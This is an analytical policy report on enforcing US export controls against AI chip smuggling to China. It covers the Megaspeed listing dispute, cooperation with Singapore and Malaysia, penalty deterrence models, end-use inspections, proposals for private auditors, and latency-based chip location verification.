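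Placement on the Entity List lasts longer but needs agreement between agencies. According to the Federal Register, a committee chaired by Commerce adds parties by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. Its other members come from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To add a party, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. It does not need to find a violation.

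### The dispute over delay

On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the end-use check, BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, along with its parent, four subsidiaries and a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips.

A week earlier, on 15 November, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had written a letter accusing Commerce of delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but Commerce had not (Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*). Cantwell also cited reports that Commerce suspended an administrative investigation of Megaspeed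 in 2025. The suspension reportedly came after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, apparently with permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS (Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*). The Justice Department had asked for the case, and Commerce imposed no interim export ban.

The departments' statement came two days after her letter. It answers part of the charge, since Commerce opened an investigation, obtained records and inspected the company, and Justice took over. That transfer could also explain why a civil investigation stopped. But the statement mentions no government restriction on Megaspeed's purchases after the check. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* points out that the statement also omits Nvidia's reported contact with investigators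 in August 2025. Nvidia says it regularly consults officials, and BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book". Members of Congress are looking into that contact and into the Nvidia holdings of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family. None of the inquiries has established improper influence.

Both accounts can be true, because investigating a company and restricting it are separate decisions. Investigators sometimes have a good reason to delay a restriction, because it can alert a suspect and end the chance to watch the network operate. That reason was weak here because Megaspeed knew about the investigation from June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive. Newspapers reported the investigation that October.

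The delay may also have allowed Megaspeed to keep buying chips. According to American media reports cited by ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026), Megaspeed bought more than $800 million of chips for Malaysia between July 2025 and February 2026. If those reports are right, Nvidia's "no sell" decision did not cut the company off, perhaps because other sellers still had stock. A denial order would have bound those sellers too. Nobody has shown publicly that these chips went to China, so the $800 million represents purchases that a restriction might have stopped, not proven diversion.

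Part of the delay may have little to do with Megaspeed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had stopped adding to the Entity List after October 2025. The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* carries a Reuters report that Commerce held off listing Chinese companies for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. That could explain the delay after October 2025, but not the four months between the check and the freeze.

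The voting rule makes the delay more puzzling. If the Treasury took part, then State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes, enough to list Megaspeed without Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and circulates proposals to it. Bessent's complaint that Commerce "had the pen" suggests control over the paperwork mattered more than the vote. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

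Critics also questioned how much the listing would achieve. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology. He argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, since they come mostly from Taiwan. BIS rejects this. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains why BIS is probably right about advanced chips, which a separate rule already covers wherever they are made. The omission matters mainly for weaker chips. For advanced chips, the listing means in practice that BIS will now presume it should refuse any application to supply Megaspeed.

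### What foreign governments contribute

American agents have no police powers in Singapore or Malaysia. They need the host government's consent to inspect a site, and its help to search a building, compel a witness to talk or arrest a suspect. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. This complicates export cases, because breaking an American licensing rule may not be a crime where the defendant lives, although lying to obtain the goods often is.

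Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police can charge someone who deceives a supplier about where servers will go. After an anonymous tip, officers raided 22 locations in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. Prosecutors now allege that executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore server business, falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies in July. Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

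In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingjie, and two more companies with acquiring the proceeds of crime. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the two companies bought 917 servers, worth more than US$100 million, from Aperia in 41 transactions. Their next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

To prove the fraud charges, prosecutors need to show that a false statement was made to the supplier, but not that a chip reached China, which they could hardly show without other countries' help. In March 2025, when the servers' last known destination was Malaysia, Home Affairs Minister K Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*).

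Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed shows the limits of this approach. It began in February 2025 and concerned possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry learned of American interest in the company only at the June check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months without coordinating. Earlier contact might have let them plan the visit together and prepare a search under Singaporean law to follow it.

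Singaporean police interviewed Huang on the day of the check and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for supplying inaccurate information about her role and returned her passport, and she left the country the same day. The United States had not announced any charge on which it could have sought her extradition. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

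Singapore has also asked Washington for information, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. American officials may have had legal reasons to withhold the rest, such as grand jury secrecy or the need to protect an intelligence source. But Singapore was left with less information for deciding whether to charge people whom American agents wanted to investigate.

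Wong has offered to arrange more American checks in Singapore, but most of the chips sold through Singapore are elsewhere. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that sales recorded in Singapore made up 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, while only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Checks at Singaporean data centres would miss servers that a Singapore company bought on paper and sent straight to Malaysia.

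In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips, under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Anyone planning to move such chips must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. This gives Malaysian officers grounds to stop an undeclared shipment even if nobody lied to the supplier, but they still have to recognise the chips, which smugglers may have relabelled.

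Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. This helps only when the buyer orders in its own name rather than through a front company. Taiwan has an agreement with the United States on sharing evidence but no extradition treaty, so American prosecutors may be unable to bring a suspect there to trial even when Taiwanese officials are willing to help build the case. China has no extradition treaty with the United States either, and most of the people who finance and receive smuggled chips are there.

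### The penalties so far

The departments said in November 2026 that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. But companies that sold chip-design software and manufacturing equipment, rather than AI chips, have paid the largest penalties.

Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, reached a settlement in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold the university about $45 million of products, using another name for the buyer. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of supercomputer work that the US government linked to nuclear weapons. Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to pay BIS a civil penalty of $95 million. After the two departments credited part of their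 penalties against each other, it paid about $140 million in total, roughly three times the value of the sales. No individual had been charged when the settlement was announced.

Applied Materials settled with BIS alone in February 2026, for about $252 million. It had sent equipment from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary had shipped it to SMIC without a licence. The equipment was worth about $126 million, and the penalty was twice that, the most BIS could demand under the civil statute. The Justice Department closed its own investigation without charging the company.

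A criminal case can add substantially to what a company pays. Applied Materials paid more in total than Cadence, but Cadence paid more per dollar of goods because its guilty plea exposed it to a criminal fine and forfeiture on top of the civil penalty.

Yearly penalty totals can differ between the calendar year and the government's fiscal year, which runs from October to September. A settlement reached in November 2025, for example, would count towards calendar 2025 but fiscal 2026. Cadence's $95 million falls in 2025 under both and makes up a large part of either total. The Applied Materials penalty falls in 2026 under both.

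The departments also claim an "eighteen-fold increase" in penalties over the Biden administration. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the known settlements. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the hard drive maker Seagate $300 million, and eighteen times that one penalty would be $5.4 billion. The penalties against Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch total $383 million, including the $36 million that The Legal 500 says BIS imposed on Bosch. The departments may be comparing particular years or typical cases, but on these figures total penalties have not risen anywhere near eighteen-fold.

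Many of these cases also depend on the Entity List. CSIS found that six of the first seven BIS enforcement actions of 2026 involved parties on the list. If BIS stops adding new front companies to it, the agency may have fewer violations to punish a few years later, even if just as many chips reach China.

### Would higher fines deter smugglers?

David Peters, the assistant secretary who heads export enforcement at BIS, argued for higher fines in February 2026.

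Suppose a smuggler gains a share *m* of the goods' value if nobody catches him, and loses *k* times their value if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, his expected profit, as a share of the goods' value, is:

(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × *k*

This falls to zero when *p* equals *m*/(*m* + *k*). Above that level, smuggling loses money on average.

Epoch AI reports black-market prices of one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, which implies an *m* of between 0.5 and 1 before the smuggler pays for transport and helpers. A *k* of 1 could represent losing only the goods. A *k* of 2 matches the civil maximum, if the smuggler keeps the goods or has already been paid for them.

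| Gain if undetected | Loses 1 times the value | Loses 2 times | Loses 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| *m* = 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |

With *m* at 0.5, doubling the loss from two to four times the value cuts the necessary chance of detection from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. That would greatly help an agency that struggles to find smugglers. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of *k* to *m*, so it would return to 20 per cent if the black-market premium also doubled. Tougher enforcement tends to raise the premium, which would cancel some of the enforcement's effect.

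BIS could not impose a penalty of four times the transaction's value by itself. The Applied Materials penalty already reached the civil limit, so Congress would have to raise that limit, or prosecutors would have to add criminal penalties, as they did with Cadence.

Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators and journalists detect 25 per cent of smuggling. If so, the table suggests that a fine of twice the value is enough to deter smuggling when *m* is 0.5, yet smuggling continued on a large scale. One reason is that detection does not always lead to a penalty. Epoch AI counts Megaspeed among its detected cases, but Megaspeed has paid no penalty. If only a third of detected smugglers paid, a smuggler's chance of paying would be about 8 per cent, too low for even a fourfold fine to deter smuggling.

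The model also leaves out prison, which probably deters people in the United States more than any fine. A businessman in Texas who faces 20 years has much more to lose than twice the value of a shipment. Legitimate manufacturers also have more to lose than the fine, because an order denying their export privileges could cost them most of their foreign sales.

For a broker in Shenzhen or Hong Kong, the omissions have the opposite effect. He may never be tried in an American court, and a shell company can go bankrupt instead of paying a penalty. His likely loss is the goods in transit, so his *k* is at most about 1, and lower if his customer has paid a deposit. Seizing more shipments or prosecuting the Americans he needs to buy for him would change his calculation, but raising the statutory maximum would hardly affect it.

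A sales manager can earn a bonus on an illegal order while the company's shareholders pay the fine years later. In such cases, higher corporate fines deter violations only if they lead the company to supervise its sales staff more closely or to report those who break the rules.

Finally, the model treats each shipment separately. Someone who makes ten shipments, each with an 11 per cent chance of detection, has about a 69 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If investigators can then trace the earlier shipments and charge for all of them, repeat smuggling is much riskier than the table shows. Their ability to do this depends on suppliers' records surviving, foreign governments sharing theirs, and agents getting to the older shipments before the five-year limit expires.

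## Inspecting data centres with officials or accredited auditors

The most direct way to check that exported chips are still where they should be is to visit the site. BIS does this through end-use checks. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, defines these as on-site visits to establish whether a party to a transaction is a reliable recipient of American goods.

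BIS makes some of these visits before it grants a licence and others after the goods have arrived. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is real and accurately described in the application. It can stop a sale to a front company, but it cannot show where the goods will go later. A post-shipment verification can show where the goods went, but they may be gone by then.

BIS also needs a licence application before it can carry out a pre-licence check. Suppliers to Malaysia and Thailand generally did not have to file one until the November 2026 rule, so BIS can now inspect buyers there before chips are shipped. It could already visit them after shipment, because post-shipment verifications also cover goods that needed no licence, as Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains.

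### How an official check works

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A BIS analyst picks a shipment using export records, licence records and intelligence reports. BIS then arranges a visit through the US embassy and the host government. An export control officer posted in the region usually makes the visit.

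The company receives a letter naming the transactions that BIS wants to confirm. According to Diaz Trade Law, the officer meets someone who understands the business and someone who knows those transactions during the visit. The officer reviews air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, and asks to see the goods or evidence of what happened to them.

BIS then gives the check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the company is using the goods as it should. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company had moved or would not cooperate.

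The EAR require foreign recipients to show BIS their records, but a visit still needs the host government's consent. The officer usually loses the element of surprise by asking, which gives a company with something to hide time to prepare.

BIS can indirectly punish a refusal to allow a check. It can put a company on its Unverified List if BIS cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions to sell to the company, and must get a signed statement from it before sending controlled goods that need no licence. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to start proceedings to move the company to the Entity List if a host government blocks the check and it is still incomplete 60 days after the listing.

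Verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, the first year of this policy. Beijing may have allowed more visits because of the threat, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that year. The threat depends on BIS being willing to list companies, and its freeze on new listings after October 2025 put that in doubt.

### The official record

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. The total covers all kinds of controlled goods, and BIS does not publish how many checks concerned AI chips.

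Congress may not learn the number either. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) describes a new law that requires BIS to report each year on end-use checks, but only those involving companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military users. The requirement would not cover checks on a newly created front company, which would be on neither list.

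BIS has also had trouble following up its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. It found 99 still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

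In 13 cases, BIS had not added Chinese parties with unsatisfactory end-use checks to the watch list it uses to screen licence applications. Its managers learned of the backlog from the audit. One supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot send reminders. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement.

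The audit on Russia and Belarus found problems with how BIS chose its targets. Most of the analysts the auditors interviewed did not know about BIS's written targeting priorities or did not use them. One analyst looked at shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Visiting a site to look for AI chips that arrived five years ago would be too late to stop a smuggler.

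BIS rated 544 of 676 checks in that audit favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. It cites the almost 20 per cent that were not favourable as evidence that the checks work. The checks did identify doubtful buyers, but in most of those cases an officer could not complete the check. The figure is also a poor guide to how common diversion is, because BIS chose these shipments for their risk.

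### What an inspector has to confirm

The Super Micro case shows how a staged site can defeat a simple inspection. The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. They allegedly reused the replicas for the Commerce Department's visit, Fortune reports. The indictment also alleges that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

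An officer who counted those machines would have found roughly the right number. Reading the serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas either, because they allegedly carried the real servers' labels.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company supply a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks in advance, and name everyone who will accompany the inspectors so that the inspectors can check their credentials on arrival. They also recommend that inspectors look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. For stronger proof, inspectors can have a running chip identify itself with a cryptographic key stored inside it, which is much harder to copy than a label.

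The serial numbers should also come from the seller, because a company that has diverted servers can leave them off its own list. Even without a reliable list, a visit can expose a large diversion if the building is too small for the number of chips the company bought.

Inspecting the machines will not reveal illegal rentals, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors use billing records and usage logs to add up how much computing each customer received.

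### How many servers to test

Testing every server would take too long at a large site, so inspectors would test a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the servers on the seller's list are missing or fake. If inspectors test *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one problem is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fraction *f* of the servers are missing or fake, each test has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a genuine one. The chance that all *n* tests do so is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one test finds a missing or fake server is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a tenth of the servers are missing or fake, 30 tests have a chance of 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent, of finding at least one of them.

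| Share missing or fake | Chance that 30 tests find at least one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 25% | More than 99% | 11 |

The number of tests needed hardly depends on the size of the site. Thirty tests work about as well on 10,000 servers as on 1,000, so sampling saves the most effort at the largest data centres. But thirty tests would probably miss an operator that diverts only 1 per cent of its servers.

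The formula works only if inspectors pick serial numbers from the list and ask staff to show them those machines, because a sample picked from the racks would never include a missing machine.

The tests also have to distinguish real servers from fakes. If a test detects a fake only half the time, 30 tests have a 79 per cent chance of exposing a site where a tenth of the servers are fake. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, where the real servers had already gone to China, one proper test of a replica would have exposed the swap, but reading a thousand labels would not have.

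### The proposal for private auditors

Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that private firms make most of the site visits. They estimate that BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips, and note that the agency has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

Under one proposal, the importer would hire and pay an export auditor. BIS would accredit the auditor and approve its audit plan, which would normally include random visits. The auditor would report any evidence of diversion to BIS, and BIS could penalise an auditor that did not carry out its audit plan. Applicants for accreditation could include accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, new specialist firms and the chip manufacturers.

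BIS could make an audit a condition of a licence, or it could create a licence exception that would let an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the buyer used an approved auditor. The January 2026 rule offers a partial precedent because it requires independent laboratory tests for H200-class chips.

The November 2026 rule makes it easier to make audits a condition of sales in South-East Asia, and BIS could also require audits of the US-headquartered companies that the rule exempts from licensing. National Law Review reports that BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

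Aarne and Grunewald argue that BIS could build on its experience with "validated end users", companies that it vets once and then allows to receive goods without individual licences. The version for data centres, which required inventory logs and half-yearly reports, would have helped, but the same rule abolished it, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

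Audits attached to licences would also miss smugglers who never apply for one, such as those in the Gatekeeper case.

### Seventy inspections a month

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. They assume that auditors visit larger sites more often.

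If *q* is the chance that an auditor visits a chip's site in a given month, the chance of at least one visit in six months is 1 − (1 − *q*)^6. This equals 95 per cent when *q* is about 39 per cent, so the estimate implies that auditors visit a typical chip's site about once every two and a half months.

Seventy visits can cover that much only if chips are concentrated in large data centres. If all sites were the same size, each would hold roughly 5,600 chips, so there would be about 180 sites for every million chips. Smaller sites would require many more visits.

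The estimated annual cost is $2.5 million per million chips, which pays for 840 inspections at about $3,000 each. This is 0.005 per cent of the chips' purchase price, which implies a price of about $50,000 per chip. In the table, those figures and the 39 per cent monthly chance stay fixed, and only the size of the sites changes.

| Chips at each site | Inspections a month per million chips | Cost a year | Share of purchase price |
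|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 70 | $2.5 million | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 390 | $14 million | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3,900 | $140 million | 0.3% |

Even in the most expensive case, inspections would cost little compared with the chips. Finding enough qualified inspectors for about 47,000 visits a year would be harder than paying for them. Auditors could save effort by visiting small sites less often, but smugglers might then set up many small buyers.

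The estimate also depends on how reliably a visit exposes diversion. If auditors recognised only half of the diversions at the sites they visited, the chance of detection within six months would fall from 95 to 73 per cent. They would need twice as many visits to restore it, which is a good reason to pay for better tests. Even at $30,000 an inspection, ten times the estimated price, 70 inspections a month would cost only about 0.05 per cent of the price of the chips.

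Six months is also much longer than smuggling may take. In the Super Micro case, $510 million of servers allegedly went to China within about three weeks. Auditors would often arrive after the chips had left, so the main benefit of inspections would be to stop the buyer's next order. That could still matter a great deal, because the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly kept buying for two years.

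BIS could not make this many visits with its present capacity. Its 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 would cover about 2.2 million chips at the proposed rate if it inspected nothing else. Ten million chips would need 8,400 visits a year, more than four times the number of checks in fiscal 2025.

Private auditors could carry out the inspections, but BIS would still have to handle their findings. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need a team of 6 to 14 people to run the programme. If the programme covered ten million chips, that team would receive 8,400 inspection results a year. BIS has already lost track of 99 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years. Unless it improves its follow-up first, the additional inspections may lead to few extra cases.

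### Who pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the importer has a reason to be lenient, because auditors that report violations may lose clients. BIS could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work, but it would first have to discover the bad work.

Research on other kinds of audit suggests this is a real danger. In *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found that audit requirements created demand from smaller companies with little incentive to get an audit voluntarily. Smaller audit firms with less experienced staff met that demand, and the researchers warn that low-quality audits may result. An importer that wants only the paperwork for its chip licence might also choose such a firm.

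*Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared several ways a global clothing brand found auditors to inspect its suppliers. The brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside ones. This does not mean that chip manufacturers should inspect their own customers, because a clothing brand uses audits partly to protect its reputation, whereas a server maker that exposes a large customer loses the sales.

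According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors have described a case in which a manufacturer's own auditor was allegedly elsewhere during an inspection he should have attended, enjoying himself at a front company's expense.

BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself, at random and for a fixed fee, while still charging the importer. Auditors would then not need to please a client to win its next contract. BIS could also repeat some inspections without warning the auditor. Repeating 5 per cent would take 42 visits a year for every million chips. If an auditor falsified 20 reports, there would be about a 64 per cent chance at that rate that BIS would repeat at least one of those inspections.

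### Objections from host countries

An importer can agree in its contract to admit a private auditor, so BIS would not have to arrange for an American official to visit each time. The host government could still object to a private firm enforcing American law on its territory, or to a local company's business records going to Washington. Auditors would also lack diplomatic protection, which could put their local staff at risk in a hostile country.

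Fulcrum argues that the American rules on Chinese-owned companies already put a heavy compliance burden on South-East Asian authorities and data centre operators, who often lack reliable ownership records. Mandatory audits would add to the operators' costs, but they might reduce the burden on governments if auditors did some of the checking and shared their reports. Singapore, which has complained of getting too little information from Washington, might welcome that.

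If a government refused to admit auditors, BIS could refuse licences for that country. The threat gives countries that want to build data centres a strong reason to agree, but refusing licences would cost American companies sales, so BIS might hesitate to do it. Audits are therefore more likely to work in Malaysia or Singapore than in China, which has more reason to resist them.

### Inspecting by video

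Video inspections would save travel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest installing fixed cameras at some sites and having staff carry a camera through others while an auditor directs them. The auditor might ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code they have just received, which would make it harder to pass off an old recording as live.

Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so an operator might replace the feed from an empty hall with fake footage. Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and record the time and place. They also suggest placing each fixed camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. These measures make forgery harder, but an operator that controls the building has plenty of time to tamper with the equipment.

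Genuine footage could also mislead an auditor, because replicas with the right labels would look as convincing on a screen as they did in the warehouse. To avoid this, the auditor would also have to test remotely whether the servers worked. Fixed cameras would be more likely to catch the preparations. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another person moving the labels, and an auditor watching that feed could have stopped the deception before the official arrived.

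### Asking for chips back

Inspectors can also avoid travel by having chips sent to them. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed that BIS pick chips at random from a central register and require their owners to send them to a nearby American office. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and return it within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to comply, which would make it difficult to bring a chip back from China in time. Grunewald co-wrote both the CNAS paper and the auditor proposal, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it might appear.

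CNAS calculates the number of requests needed to detect large-scale smuggling. If *N* chips out of a stock of *S* are missing, the number needed to find at least one with probability *p* is:

ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

This is the earlier sampling formula rearranged, where ln is the natural logarithm. If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, 229 requests give a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 requests a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

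That is a much lower standard than the one Aarne and Grunewald set. It would probably reveal large-scale smuggling, but it would miss most small smugglers. At one request a year for every 2,000 chips, a person who had diverted 500 chips would have about a 22 per cent chance of being asked for at least one of them within a year. For 5,000 chips, the chance would be about 92 per cent.

Requests to remove chips would cause little extra disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in every 2,000, because of faults. The programme would add one more in every 2,000. Removal may be harder in Nvidia's newest systems, where several processors share a board.

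Return requests may not be cheaper than visits at first. CNAS estimates that 500 requests a year would cost about $10.9 million, or nearly $22,000 each, mostly because it assumes a dedicated employee at each of 30 offices. At 5,000 requests a year, each would cost about $2,400. BIS could save money by starting in a few places, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. By CNAS's figures, staff for three offices and a central team of three would cost about $1.8 million a year.

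The method also depends on an accurate register. An unregistered chip will never be selected, and if a chip changes owner without the register being updated, the request will go to the wrong company. Smugglers could put the requested serial number on a different chip, so staff would have to read the chip's electronic identity as well as its label. An owner may also miss the deadline for an innocent reason, such as a courier's delay. A missing chip would therefore justify inspecting the owner's data centre, but it would not prove that the chip had gone to China.

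## Checking a chip's location from its own signals

An AI chip that is running and connected to a network can provide evidence of its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply can only have come from nearby. Avellar and Grunewald call this delay-based location verification. They rate it as highly effective, as they do on-site inspections, but much less intrusive because nobody has to enter the building.

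### From a delay to a distance

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret number called a private key. The chip uses it to create digital signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. As long as the private key stays secret, only that chip can produce them. Chips already use these signatures to prove that they are genuine, a process called attestation.

To check a location, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature. The server confirms that the signature came from the right chip and measures how long the exchange took. It sends a different number each time, so nobody can pass the test by replaying an old answer. It times the exchange with its own clock, so it does not have to trust the chip's.

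Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *t* milliseconds, a signal covers at most 200*t* km there and back, so the chip can be no further away than half of that:

maximum distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

The time the chip takes to sign counts as travel time unless the server subtracts it. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. It could be in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, about 320 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

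If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the maximum distance rises to 4,000 km, far enough to include Shenzhen and Shanghai. But the chip could still be next door to the server, because busy equipment and indirect cable routes also delay replies. The check is therefore useful mainly when the reply is fast enough to rule places out.

| Round trip | Maximum distance from Singapore | Cities within range | Cities out of range |
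|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Johor Bahru | Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 4 ms | 400 km | Johor Bahru, Kuala Lumpur | Jakarta, Bangkok, Shenzhen |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | All of the above, plus Jakarta and Bangkok | Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | All of the above, plus Shenzhen and Shanghai | Beijing |

A rough measurement can still be useful. If the cable from Kuala Lumpur were twice as long as the straight-line distance and network equipment added 2 milliseconds, the reply would take about 8.4 milliseconds. That would put the chip within 840 km of Singapore, well short of mainland China. A more cautious test would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The same reply would then put the chip within 1,260 km, which also excludes the mainland.

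The server has to be fairly close to the chip. A chip in Singapore would need at least 53 milliseconds to answer a server in Tokyo, about 5,300 km away, and a chip in most parts of China could answer in the same time.

Even with nearby servers, the method cannot pick out a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Kuala Lumpur, but the method might miss a server moved between Singapore and Johor Bahru, just across the strait in Malaysia, even though the move is a re-export and may need a licence.

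A fast reply can also be evidence of a violation. If a chip registered in Malaysia answered a server in Hong Kong within 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 100 km of Hong Kong. Every city in that area is in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A smuggler would try to avoid such replies, so investigators are more likely to notice that a chip has stopped answering than to receive one.

### Costs and blind spots

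Using figures from an earlier study by Brass and Aarne, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost less than $1 million to develop. They put the cost of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The random inspections that Aarne and Grunewald propose would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. The server network would cost at least as much as inspections if there were one million chips. With ten million, inspections would cost $25 million a year, while the network might cost little more than it would for one million, because each server can check many chips. The network estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail to answer.

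Engineers have built a rudimentary version of this location check for Nvidia's H100, which shows that a chip already on the market can support it. The prototype does not establish how well the check would work across millions of chips, or against an owner who wants it to fail.

The method's biggest gap is that it detects nothing until somebody installs the chip and connects it to a network. Chips in boxes cannot respond to a server, so the method would not have revealed the shipments in the Gatekeeper case or the alleged ones in the Super Micro case.

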